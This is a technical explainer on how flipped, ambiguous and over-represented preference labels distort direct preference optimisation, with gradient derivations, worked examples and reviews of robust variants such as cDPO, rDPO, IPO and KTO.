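# How noisy, ambiguous or over-represented preference pairs affect direct preference optimisation, and how to limit their influence

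## How DPO turns a preference pair into an update

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). One widely used collection, the Helpful and Harmless dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, holds 170,000 conversations between a person and an automated assistant. Each conversation ends with two candidate replies, and the one the person preferred is marked.

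Preference labels can go wrong in ordinary ways. An annotator clicks the wrong button, an interface forces a choice between two equally good replies, or the people who built the dataset took most of the rejected replies from a single weak model. DPO makes no allowance for these problems. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that it treats every reported preference as correct. A bad label's effect on the model depends on how DPO converts a preference pair into a parameter update.

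### From a comparison to a loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) kept the assumptions of this procedure but removed the reward model.

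One of those assumptions is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Under this model, even honest annotators will therefore sometimes disagree. At a gap of 2.2, one in ten will mark the lower-scoring response as better.

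Because the formula gives each response a single score, it also limits which preferences can fit together. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up, and the model has to predict that almost 99% prefer A to C. If the real figure is also 90%, no choice of scores fits all three comparisons. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger network cannot fix this misfit, because it comes from the scoring scheme. DPO can therefore misfit a dataset even when every annotator reported an honest opinion.

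The other assumption concerns how far training may move the model. RLHF looks for a policy π (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that earns high rewards, and it subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalising sum Z(x) over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

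r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of one response from that of another to the same prompt, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, and it disappears. What is left is the margin:

m = β { log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] }.

In words, m is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues minimise, averaged over all pairs, is

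L = −log σ(m),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the current policy assigns to the label. Training starts from the reference policy, so every margin is 0 at first and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. At a margin of +2 the loss is 0.13. At −2 it is 2.13.

The margin measures change from the reference policy, so a positive margin does not mean that the chosen response is now more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −80, and training moves them to −98 and −88. With β at 0.1 the margin is +1, yet the rejected response is still far more probable. Wills and colleagues make the same point in general form. The margin can also grow while both log-probabilities fall, an effect known as likelihood displacement, as Mouiche and Bahi (2026) note in *Gradient-Gated DPO*.

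A given margin represents a larger change from the reference policy when β is smaller. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments. At β = 1, a margin of 2.2 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen about ninefold relative to the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the same margin means that they have risen by a factor of roughly 3.5 billion. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes in each of a few hundred tokens can produce a factor this large.

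### The two parts of the gradient

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. To find it, differentiate L in two steps. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The derivative of m with respect to the parameters θ is β times the difference between two log-probability gradients, since the reference policy is frozen and drops out. Multiplying them gives

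∇L = −β σ(−m) [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ].

The bracket sets the direction of the update. Each term in it is the gradient of one response's log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that log-probability fastest. A training step moves along the chosen response's gradient and against the rejected one's. The bracket is small when the two responses are nearly identical, because their gradients mostly cancel, and it can be large when the responses are long and very different.

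The gradient weight σ(−m), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the bracket. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when m = 0. It falls to 0.119 if the model comes to agree with the label and m reaches +2, and rises to 0.881 if the model comes to disagree and m reaches −2. Rafailov and colleagues caption this factor "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", where "wrong" can only mean that the estimate disagrees with the label, because the formula contains no other standard of correctness.

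Deleting the weight would not help. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it and found that the language model could degenerate. The weight is needed to shrink the updates from a pair once the model has learned it, but it also gives a wrongly labelled pair its strong influence.

### Ninety correct pairs and ten flipped ones

Suppose that 90 of 100 preference pairs are labelled correctly and the other 10 are flipped, with their chosen and rejected labels swapped. Suppose also that all 100 pairs move the same margin s. This would be exactly true if 100 annotators had labelled the same two responses, and roughly true if every preference depended on the same quality, such as politeness. As the model learns to favour the better response, each correct pair has m = +s and each flipped pair has m = −s.

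| Shared margin s | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Share of total weight on the 10 flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 45% |
| 2.2 (ln 9) | 0.100 | 0.900 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 86% |

At s = 2 the correct pairs contribute 90 × 0.119 = 10.7 and the flipped pairs 10 × 0.881 = 8.8, so the flipped pairs are a tenth of the data but have about 45% of the total weight. At s = 4 the sums are 1.6 and 9.8, and the flipped pairs' share rises to about 86%. Their share grows mainly because the correct pairs lose weight. Between s = 0 and s = 4, the weight of a correct pair falls to less than a twenty-fifth of its starting value, while the weight of a flipped pair does not quite double.

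Under the shared-margin assumption, though, training settles at a margin below s = 4. The net push on s is 90 σ(−s) − 10 σ(s). This is positive at s = 2, so the margin keeps growing, but strongly negative at s = 4, where the flipped pairs reduce it. The two terms balance when σ(s)/σ(−s) = 9. Since that ratio equals e^s, the margin settles at ln 9, about 2.2, where the correct pairs and the flipped pairs each carry half the total weight.

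For any flip rate ε (the share of pairs that are flipped), the same calculation gives a resting point of ln((1 − ε)/ε). It falls to 1.39 when 20% of the labels are flipped, to 0.41 at 40%, and to zero at 50%. In this setting, flipped labels weaken the preference the model learns, but reverse it only if they make up more than half the data. Wills and colleagues prove more generally that the margin that minimises the loss is the log-odds of the label, whatever the two responses are.

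Whether ln 9 is the right margin depends on where the ten dissenting labels came from. If one person in ten really does prefer the other response, ln 9 matches people's preferences and needs no correction. If everyone agrees and the ten labels are mistakes, the margin is too small. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on how many labels favour each response. Any method that tries to discount flipped labels must therefore get the missing information elsewhere, for instance by assuming an error rate or trusting the partly trained model's predictions.

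### Why a label seen once has no finite best margin

The margin settled at ln 9 only because opposing labels acted on it. In most preference data, each pair has a single label with nothing to oppose it. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m rises, and the gradient weight shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the theorem of Wills and colleagues, a label that always points one way has infinite log-odds, so the best margin is also infinite.

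Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response wins every recorded comparison, the optimal policy gives the other a probability of zero, however strong the penalty meant to keep the model near the reference policy. With few labels, this can happen by chance, since a response that 80% of people would prefer may easily win all of the two or three recorded comparisons. With one label per pair, it always happens, because there is only one comparison to win.

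In theory, RLHF also produces an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the separate reward model underfits, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. However, training can be stopped early, and real runs end after a limited number of steps, so a finished model's margin is finite even though fully minimising the loss would make it infinite.

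The balance described above can break if the model learns, besides the shared quality s, a private term u tied to the exact wording of one flipped pair's prompt and responses. The pair's margin is then u − s. Nothing pushes u down, and at s = ln 9 the pair has a weight of 0.9, nine times that of a correct pair. As u outgrows s, the loss on the flipped pair falls towards zero and the model has memorised the error. The pair then stops holding s down, so s can rise past ln 9.

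A real language model lies somewhere between complete sharing and complete memorisation. It has far more parameters than a dataset has pairs, so it has room for private terms that each fit a single pair. But the parameters that make one polite answer more likely also make others more likely, and a short training run may end before the private terms have grown much. The balance between sharing and memorisation in a given run determines whether a flipped label mostly weakens a general lesson or mostly teaches the model one wrong answer. The model can also memorise an arbitrary label between two equally good responses, because the best margin for such a pair is 0 but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit in the direction the annotator chose.

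A high gradient weight identifies pairs where the model's ranking differs from the label, and these include correctly labelled pairs as well as flipped ones. Luo and colleagues calculate how reliably one can detect a flip from a single label when the pair's true margin d is known exactly. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 12% at a true margin of 2 and 50% at a margin of 0.

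### Flipped, ambiguous and over-represented

Researchers often call several kinds of defect "noise". *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) counts both incorrect and ambiguous pairs as noisy. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on a competing correction method, reports that recent studies put the share of noisy preferences between 20 and 40%. However, these defects affect the gradient differently, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

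In a flipped pair, the chosen and rejected labels are swapped. This reverses the bracketed term in the gradient, and the weight in front of it rises towards 1 as the model learns from the correct pairs.

A pair is ambiguous when its responses are so close, or so disputed among annotators, that the label carries little information. If the responses are near-copies, the bracket is small and the pair has little effect whichever response is preferred. If they differ greatly but are about equally good, the bracket is as large as for any other pair, and its sign is random. At a margin near 0 the weight is about a half, so for much of training such a pair can change the model more than a correct pair that the model has already learned. A 60 to 40 split among annotators is a milder case. The margin that matches this split is ln 1.5, about 0.4, but with only one recorded label, no finite margin minimises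 the loss. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a label-correction method, distinguishes clean, flipped and tied pairs and gives each type its own gradient.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, argue that prompts of this kind contribute little to training. They measure the variance of the model's preference probabilities across pairs of responses to one prompt, which is low when nearly all the pairs are close to even, and prove that the size of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of that variance. The bound applies to an average over a prompt's pairs, in which opposing updates can cancel, so it does not carry over directly to a fixed set of labels. At the first step of DPO, every preference probability is exactly one half and the variance is zero for every prompt, yet the gradient formula gives each labelled pair a weight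 of 0.5 and, in general, a nonzero gradient. Near-even pairs are harmless when their labels average out, but having one label per pair cannot ensure that they do.

Rejected responses are over-represented when one kind or source, such as curt refusals or the output of one weak model, fills a disproportionate share of the pairs. Even if all their labels are correct, the gradient terms that lower the probability of these responses are similar, so they add up, whereas unrelated terms would partly cancel.

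### One pair and many pairs

The influence of a single pair on an update is β times its gradient weight times the size of its bracketed term. The weight cannot exceed 1, but the loss does not bound the bracketed term. The constant in Guo and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the maximum response length, which suggests that long responses can have more influence than short ones at the same margin.

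A minority of pairs can come to account for much of an update. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Pythia-2.8B for three passes through a safety dataset and recorded how much of the gradient energy in each batch came from the top 30% of pairs. That share rose during training, while accuracy on held-out preferences stalled or fell. They ran DPO for three passes to expose the effect, and their own method trains for only one. The formula also predicts some concentration when the labels are clean, because easy pairs lose weight during training while hard ones keep theirs. Liu and colleagues allow for this, describing many high-loss pairs as hard but informative examples.

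Measuring energy pair by pair does not show whether the pairs push in the same direction, which can matter more to a group's combined effect than the size of any single push. Suppose n pairs each contribute a push of size g, and let c be the average cosine between the pushes of different pairs, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The combined push has size g √(n + n(n − 1)c). Forty unrelated pairs therefore push 6.3 times as hard as one pair. This factor rises to 14 if the average cosine is 0.1, and to 40 if the pushes are fully aligned.

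The gradient weight reduces such a group's influence only slowly as its margins grow. If forty aligned, correctly labelled pairs reach a margin of +2, each has a weight of 0.119, so a search for pairs with unusual influence would miss them all. Yet their weights sum to 4.8, compared with 0.5 for a single pair that the model has yet to learn. Even at a margin of +4, where each pair contributes very little, their combined weight is 0.72, more than the single pair's 0.5.

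## What DPO loses when labels are flipped on purpose

According to the shared-margin calculation, flipped labels should weaken what DPO learns even at rates far too low to reverse it. Researchers cannot test this directly on ordinary preference data because nobody knows which labels are wrong, so they take a dataset they trust, flip a known share of its labels, and measure how much worse the trained model becomes.

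### The standard experiment

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter swaps the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair with probability ε, the flip rate. Each combination of flip rate and random seed fixes which pairs are swapped, so every method under comparison trains on the same corrupted dataset. The experimenter then evaluates each model on unaltered test data and repeats the process at other flip rates.

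Every run uses the same prompts, responses and number of pairs, so any systematic difference in the results must come from the labels. An obvious comparison is also as likely to be flipped as a near-tie, because the flips are independent of content.

The procedure does not control for errors already in the data. If a share b of the labels is wrong at the start, flipping a random share ε corrects some of them and makes some correct labels wrong, so the final error rate is b + ε − 2bε. One estimate puts the existing error rate in the Helpful and Harmless dialogues at 25 to 30%. If b is 25%, an experiment that flips 20% of the labels actually trains on 35% wrong labels, and its "clean" baseline trains on 25%. Errors in the test labels also hide part of the damage. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 70% and one that is right on 80% scores 65%,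 so the measured drop is five points instead of ten.

Three outcome measures are common. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model has a positive margin. It takes little compute, but it records only the sign of each margin and doesn't test the text the model writes. Win rate is how often a judge (a person, a language model or a reward model) prefers the model's responses to another model's. This is closer to what users see, but its meaning depends on the other model. A 50% win rate means that training achieved nothing if the comparison is with the reference policy, but that the flips did no harm if it is with a DPO model trained on clean labels. Average reward, the mean score from a separate reward model, shows the size of a difference as well as its direction, but it reflects that model's errors.

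Flipping more labels can lower the win rate without lowering accuracy. In the shared-margin calculation, raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% lowers the resting margin from 2.2 to 0.85. Accuracy would not fall, because the margin is still positive, but the win rate could, because the model has moved much less towards the better responses.

### How fast performance falls

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, constructed data whose correct labels they knew, to avoid the problem of existing errors. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then had T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, write eight responses to each prompt, and grouped these into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with error rates from 5% to 50%, trained T5-Large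 on them with DPO, and used the reward model to compare T5-Large's responses before and after this training. They did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations.

When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat its starting point in more than half of the comparisons, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it did worse than before training. The paper's headline figure, a 30-point loss for ten points of noise, therefore applies only to data whose labels are already close to random.

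Gao and colleagues produced the errors in three ways. They flipped labels at random, drew labels from a Bradley-Terry formula so that close pairs were mislabelled most often, or added random error to the reward scores before comparing them, to imitate an inaccurate reward model. At equal error rates, they found no significant difference between the three.

To reach a given error rate with the Bradley-Terry method, Gao and colleagues divided the score gaps by a temperature. A temperature of 1, which leaves the formula as DPO assumes it, corresponds to an error rate between 20 and 25% on the summaries and between 25 and 30% on the dialogues. Much of what they counted as noise is therefore disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model predicts between responses of similar quality.

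Other DPO runs get worse at lower flip rates. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports win rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of 58.7% with clean labels and 56.2%, 47.6% and 42.1% with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped. The win rate fell by 8.6 points between 10% and 20%, more than three times as much as it fell between 0% and 10%. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.101 to 0.162 as more labels were flipped. The table has no margins of error, so some of the unevenness may be chance, but the total loss of 16.6 points at a 30% flip rate is not small.

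Gao and colleagues found that stronger regularisation did not help. Raising β generally failed to reduce the damage and sometimes added to it, which is unsurprising because β multiplies the updates from correct and flipped pairs alike in the gradient formula. Raising the dropout rate, the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, clearly made results worse.

Gao and colleagues filtered the data, keeping only pairs whose two responses had clearly different reward scores. A confidence threshold of 0.8 discarded more than half the data but consistently improved the win rate when the errors came from the Bradley-Terry formula or from inaccurate scores, because those errors are concentrated among pairs with similar scores. Filtering did not help against random flips, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of errors as before. At a threshold of 0.99, so few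 pairs remained that performance fell under every kind of noise.

The gains from filtering are probably a best case. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels and scored the results, and no developer has such a model for real data.

### Why the fall is slow at first

Suppose a model learns a preference by averaging what many pairs have in common. A correct pair adds to the average and a flipped pair subtracts from it, so a flip rate of ε multiplies the common signal by 1 − 2ε. The pairs also differ in irrelevant ways, which leaves a random error in the average that shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Flipping labels barely changes this error, so the dataset has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² to restore the original ratio of signal to error.

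| Flip rate | Remaining signal | Pairs needed to match 1,000 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.8 | about 1,560 |
| 20% | 0.6 | about 2,780 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25,000 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100,000 |

Raising the share of flipped labels from zero to 10% is like losing about a third of the data, which may make little difference if the dataset is large. Raising it from 30% to 40% is like losing three quarters of the data that was effectively left at 30%. Performance therefore drops little at first and then steeply when the dataset has many more pairs than training needs, but it drops from the start when the dataset was barely large enough.

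Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, make this argument precise for a simplified model. Their setting has two types of prompt and two possible one-token responses, each correct for a different type. The network represents each prompt as a vector, called an embedding. The embeddings of each type cluster around their own average direction on a sphere, following a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a bell curve. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are, and 2φ is the angle between their average directions.

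Im and Li consider two kinds of noise. In an ε-mislabelled dataset, each label flips with probability ε. In an ω-uncertain dataset, the probability of each label is σ(true reward gap / ω), so ambiguous prompts get more wrong labels, and a larger ω brings the probability of every label closer to 1/2. Their results are nearly the same for both kinds.

They also assume that training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. At that point, the line separating the two types of prompt has barely turned from the direction set by the first gradient. That direction depends on the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Random flips shrink this difference but, on average, don't change its direction.

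With N training pairs and embeddings of dimension d, their theorem states that if

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))). Here c is a constant, and C depends on how well the two clusters separate. The bound on the error does not contain ε at all. Up to the threshold, flipped labels leave the guarantee unchanged, and the threshold moves towards 50% as the dataset grows. Looser clusters, with a small γ, lower the threshold and weaken the guarantee beneath it.

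Flipping every label produces a model with exactly opposite predictions, so the expected error at a flip rate of 60% is one minus the error at 40%. The expected error must therefore be one half at a flip rate of 50%. Near 50%, the error rises almost linearly with the flip rate, with no flat stretch where additional flips have little effect.

The theorem is more useful for explaining the curve's shape than for guaranteeing results on real data. Its full statement requires cos φ to be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 1/5, and tan φ to be at most √(log N). Together, these conditions require clusters about 157 degrees apart and more than 26 billion pairs. Im and Li checked the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and found that they do have nearly equal lengths and concentrate around a direction. But the lengths and distances they report imply that the clusters are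 only about 8 degrees apart in the better separated of their two test sets.

Im and Li's experiments still support the predicted shape. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 training pairs, accuracy stayed flat up to higher flip rates when the clusters were tighter or the dataset was larger. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements expressing attitudes, to teach it which attitude to endorse. They chose these sets partly because the original labels were cleaner than those of the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. As more labels were flipped, accuracy held up longer on the better separated set, about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who cannot communicate), than on the set about wanting to remove safety precautions.

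Separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the safety-precautions set, the distance between the clusters was 3.3 for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 7.2 for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Models with greater separation tolerated flipped labels better, although beyond a certain separation the extra benefit was slight. All these tests measured accuracy on very short answers, so they do not show how flips affect the quality of long replies.

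The averaging argument also holds only if the errors are unrelated to each other. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, flipping pairs at random in some runs and selecting them by response length in others, so that the labels favoured shorter answers. With length-based flips at rates of 20% and above, the accuracy of Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, fell below that of ordinary DPO. Random flips weaken the preference that the pairs share, but their other effects mostly cancel out. Flips that all favour shorter answers teach the model to prefer brevity, and more data of the same kind would strengthen that preference.

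### Whether IPO and KTO lose less

Some methods closely related to DPO use labels differently. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains each margin towards a fixed target, whereas DPO rewards ever larger margins. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable rather than on pairs.

IPO's loss does not bound the influence of a mislabelled pair, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, claims that it does and that this makes IPO more robust. For a pair with margin m, the loss is (m − 0.5)², so the gradient grows in proportion to the distance between m and the target of 0.5. When a flipped pair's margin falls from 0 to −2, IPO's gradient becomes five times as large, while DPO's gradient weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.88. IPO does penalise margins above the target, which could reduce memorisation, but it does not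 limit the gradient from a pair whose label conflicts with the model's ranking.

Im and Li tested both DPO and IPO and found the same pattern of decline. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, report a large difference between the two. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the probe agreed with the original labels only 57 to 62% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 40%. Its errors clustered among pairs whose responses were similar in length, where the preference was most subjective.

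For each method, Galatolo and Beloucif then used a language model to judge a model trained on the probe's labels against one trained on the original labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on these dialogues that the model trained on the probe's labels won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Model | DPO: won / lost | IPO: won / lost | KTO: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 32 / 66 | 85 / 14 | 38 / 49 |
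| Gemma 3 4B | 24 / 67 | 21 / 6* | 31 / 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34 / 61 | 34 / 45 | 41 / 52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26 / 63 | 61 / 7 | 25 / 52 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17 / 63 | 23 / 36* | 28 / 40* |

\* One or both models sometimes produced degenerate text.

DPO lost by a wide margin at every size. Training on the probe's labels still improved all five DPO models over their starting points, much as Gao and colleagues found at high error rates. KTO also lost every time, but by less. IPO won with three of the five models, and Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that it tolerates noisy labels.

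Their comparisons with random labels cast doubt on that conclusion. On two other datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO trained on the probe's labels lost to IPO trained on random labels with all five models. With Llama 3.2 1B on Nectar, the probe-labelled model beat the one trained on original labels by 73% to 1% but lost to the one trained on random labels by 69% to 12%, so the models ranked in the reverse order of label quality. IPO may have appeared tolerant of bad labels only because it trained poorly and gained nothing from good ones. Galatolo and Beloucif used the same β and learning rate for every method, and those settings may not have suited IPO.

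A small human evaluation of 250 response pairs in total does not settle the matter. Annotators preferred the probe-labelled IPO version of Llama 3.2 3B to the version trained on original labels by 76% to 19%, but the automated judge had preferred the original-label version by 45% to 34%.

KTO's advantage over DPO is more believable on the dialogues, because KTO did respond to label quality, with the probe's labels beating random ones for every model on every dataset. The advantage did not hold on UltraFeedback, where KTO's probe-labelled models did worse against their original-label counterparts than DPO's did at all five sizes. *SeaPO* (2025) gives KTO some support, but only indirectly, because it tested ambiguous pairs rather than flipped ones. When the rejected response was picked at random from the alternatives, so that both responses in a pair might be correct, DPO's results fluctuated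 slightly while KTO's improved a little.

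## First view: correct the loss for an assumed error rate

Suppose an interface fault swaps one label in ten at random, and 74% of the recorded labels favour response A over response B. We can recover the true share p without knowing which labels are wrong, because the recorded share must equal 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which makes p 80%. Supporters of the first remedy apply the same reasoning to DPO. They argue that if labels flip at random and at a known rate, a developer can adjust the loss so that training has the right target on average, without having to identify the wrong labels.

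Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both adjust the DPO loss using only one extra input, an assumed flip rate ε, but they change DPO's gradient weights in opposite directions.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed cDPO in *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences and Relationship to IPO* (2023). The method treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, and averages the DPO losses for the two cases:

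L_c = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Because −log σ(−m) equals m − log σ(m), this simplifies to

L_c = −log σ(m) + εm,

which is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. The gradient weight becomes σ(−m) − ε, as Chowdhury and colleagues show.

This weight reaches zero at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 when ε is 0.1. At larger margins the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. A pair labelled only once therefore has a finite optimal margin, unlike under ordinary DPO. If the model memorises a flipped pair, it still learns the wrong preference, but the margin stops growing at about 2.2.

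### IPO's fixed target

IPO also gives every pair a finite target, but without assuming an error rate. DPO's margins can grow without limit because its objective uses the log-odds of the preference probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replaced the log-odds with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. At the optimum, the margin between two responses equals the difference between their chances of beating a randomly drawn response.

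Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally common and everyone prefers A. Against a random draw, A is compared with B half the time and always wins. The other half of the time it is compared with itself, and it counts as winning half of those comparisons. A's chance of winning is therefore 3/4 and B's is 1/4. The difference, 0.5, is the target in IPO's loss.

cDPO has the same target if ε is about 0.38, so IPO is the more cautious method at the error rates that developers usually assume. Unlike IPO's gradient, cDPO's weight is also bounded, since it always lies between −ε and 1 − ε. In the example of ninety correct pairs and ten flipped ones, IPO settles at a shared margin of 0.4, compared with 0.5 if all the labels were correct.

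Margins measure change from the reference policy, so a model can reach either target and still rank the responses wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model with zero IPO loss on a pair still ranks it wrongly exactly when the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 0.5/β in log-probability. With β at 0.1, this limit is 5. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 20, a model that reaches the IPO target therefore still ranks the pair wrongly, whereas cDPO's target of 2.2 corresponds to a change of 22, just enough to reverse the ranking.

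### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues objected that cDPO aims at the wrong quantity. Averaged over random flips, its loss does not equal the DPO loss on clean labels. Their alternative subtracts the loss for the reversed label and rescales the result:

L_r = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This simplifies to −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO rewards a large margin, which cDPO penalises. The gradient weight in rDPO is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

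The subtraction works because it makes the average rDPO loss over correct and flipped labels equal the clean DPO loss. Suppose a pair's correct label gives a margin of 2 and ε is 0.1. The clean loss is then 0.127. If the recorded label is correct, the rDPO loss is 0.127 − 0.25 = −0.123. If the label is flipped, the margin is −2 and the rDPO loss is 2.127 + 0.25 = 2.377. The label is correct nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, the same as the clean loss. This holds at every margin and for every ε below one half. The rDPO loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean loss, though any single value may be far off.

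Here are the weights from each method in the ninety-and-ten example, with a shared margin of 2 and ε set to the true error rate of 0.1.

| Method | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Net push of 100 pairs | Where the shared margin settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | +1.9 | 2.2 |
| cDPO | 0.019 | 0.781 | −6.1 | 1.5 |
| rDPO | 0.244 | 1.006 | +11.9 | no finite limit |
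| DPO, all 100 labels correct | 0.119 | none | +11.9 | no finite limit |

rDPO gives exactly the same net push as 100 clean pairs. cDPO moves further from the clean result than uncorrected DPO does, because averaging in the loss for the reversed label has the same expected effect as flipping another 10% of the labels at random. The combined flip rate is 0.1 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.01 = 18%, and the margin settles at ln(0.82/0.18), about 1.5.

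Neither cDPO nor rDPO singles out suspect pairs. cDPO subtracts 0.1 from every weight and rDPO adds 0.125, so the flipped pair's weight exceeds the correct pair's by 0.762 under all three losses. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on each flipped pair, but reply that it also pushes harder on the correct pairs, which are in the majority. With ninety correct pairs and ten flipped ones, adding 0.125 to each weight increases the net push in the correct direction by 80 × 0.125 = 10, exactly the amount the ten flips had removed.

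Their experiment on film reviews produced the same ordering. With 40% of labels flipped and the true flip rate supplied, mean reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO.

The same assumption about errors can produce a loss that does discount suspect pairs. If labels flip at rate ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and a developer could minimise its negative logarithm. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on this exact loss, then reject both for the same bias. The criticism is weaker for the exact loss. Its average value does differ from the clean DPO loss, but in the ninety-and-ten example its minimum is in the right place, with no finite limit on the shared margin. Unlike in cDPO or rDPO, its weight for a contradicted pair eventually falls towards zero as the margin becomes more negative. At ε = 0.1, the weight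 is 0.40 at a margin of 0 and 0.43 at −2, but only 0.12 at −4.

### Shared lessons and memorised pairs

rDPO looks better in the table because all the pairs there share one margin. It has a serious weakness if the model can memorise pairs separately, because its weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, even a perfectly learned pair keeps a weight of at least 0.125, and its loss keeps falling without limit, almost in proportion to the increase in margin. rDPO therefore keeps updating the model on a memorised error at a steady rate, whereas the updates from ordinary DPO shrink towards zero.

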